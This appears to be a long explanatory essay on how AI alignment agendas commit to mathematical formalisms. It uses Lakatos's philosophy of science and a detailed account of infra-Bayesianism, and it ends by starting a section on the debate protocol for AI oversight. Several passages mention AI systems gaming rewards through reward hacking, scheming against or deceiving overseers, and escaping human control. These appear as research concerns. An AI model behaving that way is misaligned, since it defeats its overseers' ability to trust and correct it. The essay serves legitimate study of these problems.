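# How tightly an AI alignment research agenda should commit to one formalism

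## What it means for an agenda to commit to a formalism

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. Both *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) give this as the common definition. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. Much of the work today is engineering. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. But much of the concern is about systems more capable than any that exist, and researchers cannot yet test their methods on those systems.

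A research agenda is a plan that sets out which problems to solve, by what methods, and why solving them would help align AI. A well-known one is the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits with turning philosophers' fears about superintelligence into technical work. *Concrete Problems* lists five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking (where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted), keeping supervision adequate as tasks grow, making exploration safe, and keeping systems robust when conditions differ from those in training. Researchers can work on problems like these in many mathematical languages, or without using one at all.

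Some agendas adopt a formalism, a fixed set of mathematical definitions that researchers use to state problems and prove results. Definitions and theorems make a plan precise, and outsiders can check them. They can also commit researchers to years of work on a mathematical model that fits real AI systems badly. The people who run agendas have made very different choices about how tightly to commit to one formalism.

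### Why there are so many agendas

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace part of the disorder to the word "alignment". Researchers differ on what should be aligned and what it should be aligned with. Some want a system to reliably do what its developers or users ask. Others look at deployed systems in their social setting, and call a recommender system misaligned if it feeds addiction or polarisation, even when it works as its makers intended. The researchers who brought the phrase "AI alignment" into use around 2016 feared instead that a very capable system would pursue its own aims and escape human control.

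These aims can conflict. Training a model to make up fewer facts helps address misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover may think it also makes the model more competent and so better placed to scheme against its overseers. Jha and colleagues identify this conflict through conceptual analysis and leave the question of how often it arises in practice to future experiments.

In most sciences, experiments rule out some of the competing views. Physicists gave up classical mechanics at small scales because quantum mechanics predicted the measurements better. The essay *Disagreements about Alignment* explains that alignment lacks this filter because rival agendas often differ only in their predictions about systems that do not exist yet. Researchers also disagree about how far success on present systems carries over to stronger ones, so even a clean experiment may not change either side's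 view. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that theory has to settle some of the questions that experiments cannot.

The survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises about 800 links, and its companion page, *Orthodox Problems*, matches 24 agendas to a single problem, the difficulty of specifying human values. These counts are rough, since the reviewers were working outside their specialities for most entries and spent about two hours on each. The listed problems are also core assumptions of one view of the field, which other researchers may not share. A result in one agenda need not hold in another that starts from different definitions.

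### Goal, language and bridge

An agenda can commit to a goal, a mathematical language or a bridge principle without committing to the others. The goal specifies which systems to align, and with what. The mathematical language is the formalism. The bridge principle is the informal claim that connects a theorem or a toy result to real AI systems.

Researchers with much the same goal choose very different formalisms. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a system learns from, and proposes to reduce this problem to generalization, or how well learning carries over to new cases. *Intrinsic Barriers* treats alignment as reaching agreement and uses complexity theory to study how hard that is. *Relative Principals* borrows the economic model of a principal who delegates a task to an agent. None of these choices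 follows from the goal, and each brings assumptions. Measuring the gap between a proxy and the true objective, for instance, assumes that a true objective exists. Großmann denies that human values supply a single, stable one, because they differ between people, conflict, and change over time, partly under the influence of AI systems.

An agenda can depend heavily on bridge principles even when it uses no mathematics. The *Inoculation prompting* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes a training method in which developers prompt a model to misbehave mildly, so that mild misbehaviour does not become a general habit. The entry lists about a dozen assumptions behind the hope that this will help, including that models will find it hard to deceive without practice and that they learn roughly human concepts. An experiment could show that the method works on a present-day model without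 testing most of these assumptions.

An agenda's commitment to a formalism is how much of the agenda researchers would have to give up if the formalism proved wrong or unsuitable. Commitment differs from rigour. A group that uses probability theory to sharpen one conjecture can prove its results to the highest standard and still switch tools next year. But a group whose open problems all concern one kind of mathematical object would have to give up all of them if it dropped that object.

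### A true theorem and a false conclusion

The no-free-lunch theorem of machine learning shows how a proof can be valid while its bridge principle is false. A learner here is a procedure that takes labelled examples and predicts the labels of new ones. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages 50% across all possible yes-or-no labelling problems.

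If two examples remain unseen and each has one of two labels, there are four ways to label them. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the last, so its average accuracy is one half. The average stays the same with more unseen examples or a better learner, because when all labellings are weighted equally, the training data carry no information about the unseen labels.

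Many people concluded from this that no single learner can do well across the problems that matter, so each problem needs its own specialised method. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the consequence in its strongest form, that general intelligence would be essentially futile, and rejects it. The conclusion depends on the further assumption that random data are as likely to occur in the world as structured data.

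Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them, so data with a pattern have low complexity. Random data almost never do. For a string of random bits, the chance that some program at least *k* bits shorter than the string outputs it is at most 2^(1−*k*), which is less than one in a million for *k* = 21. Yet Goldblum and colleagues could compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by a wide margin. They also reshaped tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to computer vision networks, which generalised well even though the tables had no spatial structure. The theorem is still correct, but the claim about AI that people drew from it is false.

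The argument persists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* describes a paper that uses the theorem to argue against any definition of artificial general intelligence that claims complete generality. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* covers an exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted the theorem's practical constraint. But he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and only the latter has to handle every possible problem.

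*Disagreements about Alignment*, following the researcher Adam Shimi, raises the same doubt about theorems in alignment. A result about idealised environments may not carry over to the real world, and a result about "most" cases may depend on an inaccurate definition of "most", as the no-free-lunch argument did.

### Popper, Lakatos and the planet Neptune

If a true theorem can support a false claim, an agenda needs some other way to find out that it is wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was led to this view by the contrast between Einstein's theory and Freud's. Einstein's relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which seemed very unlikely on the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's observations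 of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper thought Freud's followers could fit any human behaviour into their theory. He asked scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

Großmann similarly criticises loose talk of misalignment. If nobody specifies the intended behaviour in advance, people can call almost any harmful outcome "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. He points to negligence law, where courts judge an act by what a person could have known at the time.

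Imre Lakatos began as a follower of Popper but thought falsifiability too strict a standard, because good scientists routinely keep theories that observations contradict. His favourite example was Newtonian astronomy. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) called Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation the hard core of a research programme, meaning the claims that its members will not give up. To predict anything about the night sky from these laws, astronomers must add assumptions about the positions and masses of the planets, the atmosphere, and their instruments. Lakatos called these assumptions the protective belt, because astronomers protect the core by adjusting them when a prediction fails.

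In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its calculated path. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each kept Newton's laws and changed the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around them. They supposed that an eighth planet was pulling on Uranus, and each worked out where it must be. Johann Galle found Neptune there from the Berlin observatory. Popper liked to cite this as a severe test that Newton's theory had passed. Lakatos argued that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's laws and blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt that hid the planet.

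Lakatos cared about the kind of repair. A programme is progressive if its changes predict new things and observers then confirm some of them, as they did with Neptune. It is degenerating if its changes only explain away failures. Popper ended up fairly close to this view, accepting repairs to auxiliary assumptions and objecting only to those whose sole purpose was to escape refutation.

The verdict can take a long time. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions. The obvious repair was to posit another unseen body, but there seems to be no such body. Astronomers lived with the anomaly for decades until Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought they had been right to wait.

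An agenda is strongly committed to a formalism when the formalism is part of its hard core. When a result goes badly, researchers will keep the formalism and revise the bridge principle or add a condition to the theorem. If the commitment is weak, the formalism belongs to the protective belt, and they may replace it.

Lakatos had a separate idea for programmes that produce mainly theorems rather than predictions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. His formal work led to sub-problems, which led to more sub-problems. He solved many of them and, by Lakatos's account, ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift. Lakatos had no objection to a programme that ends up solving a different problem from the one it began with, provided the new problem is at least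 as interesting.

Lakatos asked for patience with young research programmes, which "may take decades before they get off the ground". Philosophers have objected that researchers can seldom use such a patient standard to decide when to abandon a programme. This problem is acute in AI alignment, where nearly all agendas are young enough to qualify for that patience.

### Three measures and eight cases

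Alignment researchers have asked such questions about their own field. In her essays on the philosophy of science of alignment, Nora Ammann asks what counts as evidence and how to measure progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes turning some of her advice, such as registering predictions in advance, into enforceable rules. Three narrower measures are enough to compare agendas that have little else in common.

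An agenda's testability depends on what results would count against it, and at which level. A proof can contain an error, a conjecture can have a counterexample, and a bridge principle can fail in an experiment, as one did when vision networks learned from airline tables. The goal is the hardest level to test, because the result that would count against it is the discovery that achieving it does not help to align AI. The level matters because researchers can often accommodate a bad result at one level by changing something at another.

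An agenda makes progress when people learn something they did not know before. The number of papers it produces does not measure this, as the example of Carnap's urns shows. A proof that some method cannot work counts as progress, even if it ends the line of research that produced it.

Outside contribution concerns which outsiders have produced results and how much preparation they needed. An outsider is a researcher who has not worked with the agenda's authors and must rely on their published work. *Disagreements about Alignment* describes newcomers who have to search through comment threads for the best arguments about an agenda's assumptions, and raises the question of how many people fully understand the agenda of Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. A published formalism can help because a mathematician can work on a well-posed problem without asking what its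 author meant, but few will try if the definitions take a year to learn.

The evidence comes from eight agendas, chosen because they differ in what their researchers did with a formalism once work was under way, and because each left a public record long enough to follow. Requiring such a record favours agendas that attracted attention over those that were abandoned with little notice, and eight chosen cases cannot show how often commitment helps.

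Two agendas kept or repaired their formalism: infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning under deep uncertainty, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The Alignment Research Center narrowed an open question to a specific bet. Work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would arrive at the same high-level concepts, formalized only part of its hypothesis. The other four agendas loosened or abandoned their original commitments. Alex Turner moved from theorems about power-seeking to shard theory, an informal account of how training forms values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from a list of formal problems to a broader effort at clarification. Researchers who used sparse autoencoders to split a neural network's activity into simple parts dropped their mathematical picture after comparison tests. Safeguarded AI, a British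 programme for formally verifying AI systems, changed its aim.

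## Infra-Bayesianism: one mathematical framework held since 2020

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and act when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, and they presented it in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was an early funder. Kosoy now publishes in academic journals and conferences, but she and her collaborators still state their problems in the same mathematical language.

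### When every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. It updates these probabilities as observations come in. Theorists call the setting realizable if the true environment is among the hypotheses and the prior gives it more than zero probability. The learner's predictions will then come to match what happens, but this isn't guaranteed if the true environment is missing from the hypotheses.

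*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that watches coin flips. The learner assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* flips, it gives the next head a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the coin does have a fixed bias, this estimate converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimate settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best that the learner's hypotheses allow. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, the learner never settles on a good approximation. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome of that run, and then the other outcome comes up for a run twice as long.

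No real agent can ensure realizability, because the world is far more complex than any agent in it and contains the agent itself. Other agents make realizability even harder to ensure. If a predictor has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of the predictor, because that model would have to include a perfect model of Bob himself.

Kosoy's response is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. A household robot, for instance, may be able to predict how a cup will move but know only rough limits on what the people around it will do. Its hypothesis is then a credal set, a non-empty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. (Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.) The agent gives no probabilities to the members. It values an option by its lower expectation, the average result under the least favourable member:

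E_Ψ[*f*] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[*f*]

Here Ψ is the credal set and *f* is the reward. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian. Such models have "a long pedigree", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Kosoy and Appel's contribution was to build a theory of learning on credal sets, which already existed.

### A bet against a predictor

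Gelb's main example is a bet on two yes/no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. A predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask, and the player can answer yes or no, or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and the player's replies.

Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his reply doesn't affect the truth. He thinks he has an even chance of being right, expects to gain 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 a round, and bets. But he is right on both questions only a quarter of the time. In every other case Omega can pick a question that he will get wrong, so he averages 1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475 a round.

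Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her hypothesis fixes the chances of the answers but leaves open how Omega chooses which question to ask. Her credal set therefore includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. Under that distribution, she too would lose $0.475 a round by answering yes to both questions. Every other way of betting also loses under some distribution in the set, while declining is worth zero under all of them, so she declines.

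A Bayesian could also avoid the loss by including hypotheses in which the truth and Omega's choice depend on his reply. Gelb grants that Bob can do this if he accepts an odd causal structure for the world. Ingrid's advantage is that she avoids the loss without modeling Omega. But with the same credal set, she would turn down the bet even if Omega were harmless and chose the questions by tossing a coin, and would give up five cents a round.

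### The update rule

An agent that acts over time must also update its beliefs, and the obvious way of updating a credal set can make the agent abandon its plans. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone draws a ball, and the agent gets $1 if it is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the agent learns this, bets on red or black, and gets $1 if the bet is right.

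Before the draw, a plan to bet on black is worth two thirds of a dollar whatever the ratio of black to yellow, since those two colors together make up 60 of the 90 balls. A plan to bet on red could be worth as little as one third of a dollar, if there are no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it discards the yellow outcome from every distribution, black may have no chance, while red still has at least one in three. The agent then switches to red, abandoning a plan it had good reason to make.

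Kosoy and Appel prevent this by having the agent keep account of what it would have received in the branch that did not happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the finite version. The agent's belief is a set Ψ of affine measures, each of which combines a probability distribution μ over histories with a scale λ and an offset *b*, neither of them negative. The value of a policy is

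V = min over (λμ, *b*) in Ψ of λ · E_μ[*f*] + *b*

where *f* is now the total return over a history, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value. If every λ is 1 and every *b* is 0, this is the lower expectation over a credal set.

When the agent observes an event, it restricts each μ to the histories that fit the event. It then adds to *b* the return it had expected from the excluded histories, λ · E_μ[*f* × (1 if excluded, 0 if not)]. Finally, it rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed return of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 has value 1. In the urn example, the offset equals the probability of yellow. With the offset included, black is still worth two thirds and red one third, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains a single affine measure, the rule matches ordinary Bayesian updating.

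### Kosoy's case for theory first

Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy argued that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without such a theory, because an AI system's behaviour may depart abruptly from a trend, or developers may switch to different algorithms. She said that researchers who only extend measured trends look one step ahead and miss a cliff three steps ahead.

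Kosoy also thinks that theorists can make a lot of progress without new data. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study them by proof, unlike an unknown physical phenomenon. They still need true assumptions about the world in which the algorithms run, but she considers it very plausible that physics and other sciences already provide enough of these. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her fullest statement of the plan, draws a comparison with cryptography. A security proof reduces the question of whether a protocol is secure to whether a few stated assumptions hold, though it won't stop someone from using a birthday as a password.

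Kosoy described three ways the theory might apply to real systems. Researchers might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or use it to design new kinds of AI whose behaviour they can prove things about. If neither worked, engineers might reason by analogy, as they did when they based deep Q-learning on a simpler algorithm that mathematicians understood. She had not begun to test these bridge principles. She told Petillo that her research had much less contact with experiment than some other theoretical work, and that she planned to set up an experimental group but had not got around to it.

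Kosoy also argues that any fundamental question about intelligent agency is relevant to alignment. Her reasoning is that an AI lacking some aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous systems, while an AI with an aspect that nobody understands is probably misaligned. This makes it hard to test whether the agenda serves its goal, because no fundamental question about agency could turn out to be irrelevant. The argument gives researchers no way to notice if they have drifted into problems that matter only to the formalism, as Lakatos thought Carnap did.

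### The wider agenda

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Kosoy's 2023 plan describes what a theory of real agents would need beyond this, such as limits on computing power, guarantees for the environment the agent is actually in, and goals about things it cannot observe.

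Infra-Bayesian learning is only the third of 18 research directions in the plan, and Kosoy complains that people often conflate it with the whole plan. The next two directions are other ways of handling non-realizability. One relies on special properties of priors that favour simplicity. The other, agnostic learning, requires the learner to do about as well as its best available hypothesis allows. But Kosoy did not see how either could reproduce infra-Bayesianism's treatment of Newcomb's problem or its account of agents as part of the physical world. If infra-Bayesianism failed, the goal of a theory of agents would remain, but these two results and the alignment method Kosoy hopes to build on them would need a new foundation.

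In Newcomb's problem, a player sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. The opaque box contains $1 million only if a reliable predictor foresaw that the player would take it alone. Taking both adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, yet people who take only the opaque box end up richer. Kosoy considers this a case of non-realizability, because the predictor simulates the player, so the player cannot simulate the predictor. In an AXRP (2021) interview, she claimed infra-Bayesianism solves a very large class of such problems "in a way that's completely mathematically formal". The 2023 plan lists this among the agenda's established results.

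The account of agents as part of the world is more ambitious. AIXI describes everything in terms of its own inputs and outputs, which distorts its measure of simplicity. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of an agent that takes seriously the hypothesis that a physical constant will double if every pixel of its camera shows the same colour. This hypothesis is short in terms of pixels but extremely complicated in terms of physics. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposed agents whose hypotheses concern physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines from such a hypothesis which computations the universe runs. The agent's goals are about those computations, including the ones that make up people's minds.

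The original transform had an unwelcome consequence, the monotonicity principle. Every hypothesis it produced allowed that the universe might run all computations. An agent that judges its options by the worst case would then gain nothing by preventing a bad computation, such as one that amounts to somebody's suffering, because the worst case would contain it anyway. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after its publication, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework. Every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". She had also made little progress on the framework's open problems.

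*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offered a repair in April 2025. It defines a new transform that starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis permits, and proves that this transform can produce any hypothesis of the right kind. Kosoy calls the solution "seemingly satisfactory". In Lakatos's terms, the repair changed the protective belt but not the hard core. The new definition is more general than the old, so the repair does more than block one objection, but it led to no new prediction that anyone could check. The closest thing to one is a speculation in the same post that AI systems may come to behave like physicalist agents as they develop, and the post proposes no test of this.

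Kosoy's proposed alignment method would use this machinery to find out what a person wants. She called it Physicalist Superimitation in 2023 and has since renamed it Computational Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would identify all the agents in that universe and pick out its user, for instance by the tight causal loop between them. It would infer the user's values from how the user would act in different situations, then choose the policy that best serves those values across all the hypotheses.

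Kosoy describes the method as informal and says that the case for the agenda doesn't depend on it. The method needs a way to infer values from behaviour, and she conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour almost determines its utility function, the numerical measure of what it wants. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. People could discover that it was false because she had stated it precisely. The method also requires that two physicalist agents reach similar conclusions if they have similar starting beliefs and share most of their evidence. That conjecture is still informal, so no counterexample could settle it yet.

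The agenda's theorems cover the update rule, the treatment of predictors, the new bridge transform and learning in simple environments. It is still only a hope that an efficient learner could have hypotheses rich enough for the real world, or that the alignment method can be proved safe. In 2023 Kosoy thought progress had been pretty good for the hours spent and saw no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project. She also wrote that most of the work remained and that it was much harder to say whether a solution would arrive in time.

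### What the learning theorems show

Most of the recent results concern bandits, a class of problems named after slot machines. On each round the learner picks an arm, sees an outcome and collects a reward. In her master's thesis, Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave each arm an unknown credal set. On every round an adversary picks a distribution from the set that belongs to the chosen arm, and the outcome comes from that distribution. The learner competes with somebody who knows all the credal sets but not the adversary's choices. Its regret after *T* rounds is

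R_T = *T* · V* − E[total reward]

where V* is the highest lower expectation of any arm. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For a family of problems in which simple equations define the credal sets, Kosoy found a learner whose regret grows roughly as √*T*, so that a hundred times as many rounds bring only about ten times the regret.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to a much wider range of decisions, including episodic reinforcement learning. Their upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they are enough to determine which sets of hypotheses can be learned with regret that grows as some power of *T* below one. They also point out that if the environment is more favorable than the worst case and one of the hypotheses captures this, a learner with low regret will earn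 an average reward close to or above what that hypothesis guarantees. Their algorithm may need an impractical amount of computing. In June 2025 Kosoy announced a further paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, which applies the idea to prediction. In that setting, a hypothesis permits several labels for each case, and the learner has to guess any one of them.

Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) addresses computing time. Their basic learner keeps, for each arm, a region of outcomes it treats as possible. It plays the arm with the best worst case within that region for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region. This happens at most about log *n* times, and each such block adds at most about *n* to the regret. Every other block adds about √*n*, and there are at most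 *T*/*n* of them, so the total is about *n* log *n* + *T*/√*n*. The best choice of *n* gives regret of about *T*^(2/3). A refined version ends a block as soon as there is enough evidence and reduces regret to about √*T*, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Both versions run in polynomial time, so the computation grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement from *T*^(2/3) to √*T*.

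They also proved that the result barely generalises. Their efficient learner requires the possible outcomes to form a ball. If the outcomes instead form a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle), the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Two other small changes also make it NP-hard. These are worst-case results about particular classes, and some richer class may have a structure that keeps learning easy. Still, they are the closest thing in the published work to evidence against the agenda, which needs hypotheses that are both rich enough for the real world and efficient to learn.

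The 2023 plan listed four next steps for this work. By Kosoy's account, the 2025 theory exceeded the goal of one of them, and the 2026 paper partly answers another, the question of how much computation is required. Work on the formalism has thus progressed steadily, with open questions from one paper becoming theorems in the next. But Kosoy and Pathak, who repeat Kosoy's view that efficient learners for unrealizable problems are crucial to alignment, call their own result "a small step in that direction".

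### The first implementation

In 2026, Aryal and colleagues built the first working reinforcement learning agent to use these mathematical objects. Their program stores only the corner points of the set of affine measures, since the minimum always lies at one of them. On ordinary two-armed bandits with a single affine measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

Aryal and colleagues next tried a bandit in which an unknown mechanism resets the chance of a reward on every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents did worse in their worst cases, but the researchers had given them priors that were certain of one extreme corner of the range. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior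 would also choose the second arm.

Another experiment used a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns $10α on average and taking both earns $(1 + 10(1 − α)), so taking one box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent switched from two boxes to one at that threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule and involved no learning.

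In the most informative experiment, an agent chooses between two arms, one paying $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. In a risky world the better arm is also a trap, with a chance of losing $1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one and guards against both cases.

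| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior in dangerous worlds and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's because it kept guarding against a trap that was rarely there. The comparison includes no Bayesian with a moderate prior, say 50%, which might have been cautious enough in the risky worlds too. The results therefore support the claim that the method protects against a badly wrong prior, but they don't show that it is the best protection.

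All these problems are stateless, meaning an action never changes the situation the agent faces next, and they have few possible outcomes and hypotheses. The agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. Aryal and colleagues leave to future work both larger problems and the use of neural networks in place of explicit lists of hypotheses.

### A reader's objection

Before he became Kosoy's co-author, Vinayak Pathak questioned the theory's starting point in a comment on Gelb's introduction. He agreed that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself but doubted that learning requires simulation. In his example, a learner must identify a hidden function that assigns a number to every graph, meaning a set of points with links between some of them. The number is the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another under one hypothesis, and the size of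 the largest group with no links between them under the other. Both are so hard to compute that an efficient learner cannot simulate its own hypotheses, but it can find the right one with a single query. If it submits a graph of *n* points with every possible link, the answer is *n* under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the whole set of hypotheses and not on how complex each one is.

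Kosoy replied that this was true but mostly immaterial. She argued that, outside contrived examples, people rarely find a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn but contains members that are infeasible to evaluate. She thought it extremely implausible that a set people could specify in practice and a machine could learn would contain an exact description of the universe.

Her reply is a judgement of plausibility rather than a theorem, though a counterexample is hard to imagine. It leaves open how much non-realizability matters. A wrong hypothesis can be good enough, such as treating the alternating coin as fair. The extra machinery of infra-Bayesianism helps when every available approximation fails, as with the doubling runs or an opponent like Omega. How often advanced AI systems will face such cases is an empirical question that can't be settled with regret bounds. Pathak seems to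 have come to see the problem as important. In a 2026 paper, he and Kosoy argue that realizability is especially doubtful when several agents learn about one another.

### How outsiders found a way in

For years, the theory was hard for newcomers to learn. Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend their 2020 sequence as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and they did not write it with teaching in mind. In March 2022 Kosoy advertised a paid job helping to communicate infra-Bayesianism, and a prize for work on the agenda followed later that year. Another contributor wrote exercises that let readers work out much of the theory themselves. A reading list appeared in 2023 and video lectures in 2024.

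Kosoy believed that newcomers could be useful quickly. In her 2023 plan, she disputed the view of Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, that adding people to an alignment programme does little to speed it up. She wrote that her agenda had many "shovel-ready" problems that people could work on in parallel. But she also found that her mostly technical writing left readers confused about why the problems mattered, which she had to explain repeatedly in private.

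Kosoy and Appel now recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as the introduction. It began to appear in May 2025, almost five years after the original, and explains the motivation, then ordinary reinforcement learning, then the infra-Bayesian version. MIRI commissioned the first part, and Gelb finished it at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Kosoy leads the research. The recent papers also use terms that other learning theorists know. For example, Kosoy's "imprecise bandits" are now called "robust bandits", which connects them to existing work on robust decision-making.

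The implementation, by 14 participants in a mentorship project and their mentor, appeared the year after Gelb's introduction and cites it. One of the 15 authors is independent, the others list universities or colleges in several countries, and none lists CORAL. This suggests that a readable explanation helped outsiders more than five years of a precise formalism had, although the mentorship programme also supplied money and organisation. The theorems still come from people close to Kosoy. Appel and Pathak both list CORAL as their affiliation, and the British agency ARIA helped fund the work.

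## Debate: a formal protocol that failed a test and was repaired

Infra-Bayesianism has had very little experimental testing. Debate also began with a theorem, but people can play it as a game, and researchers who did so found a serious problem within about two years.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a system answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the last point on which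 the debaters still disagree, rather than everything about both places.

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system trained to win should learn to tell the truth.

### Counting primes with a weak judge

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to estimate how far debate could expand the range of questions a judge can answer. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which on its own can answer the questions in the class P. If a debater may show the judge a piece of evidence to check, the judge can answer any question in NP, such as whether a large set of classes can be scheduled without clashes. Letting an opponent reply expands the range again, and so does each further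 turn.

If the debaters play optimally over a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. The proof is short because theorists already knew how to rewrite every PSPACE problem as a game of this length, in which the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

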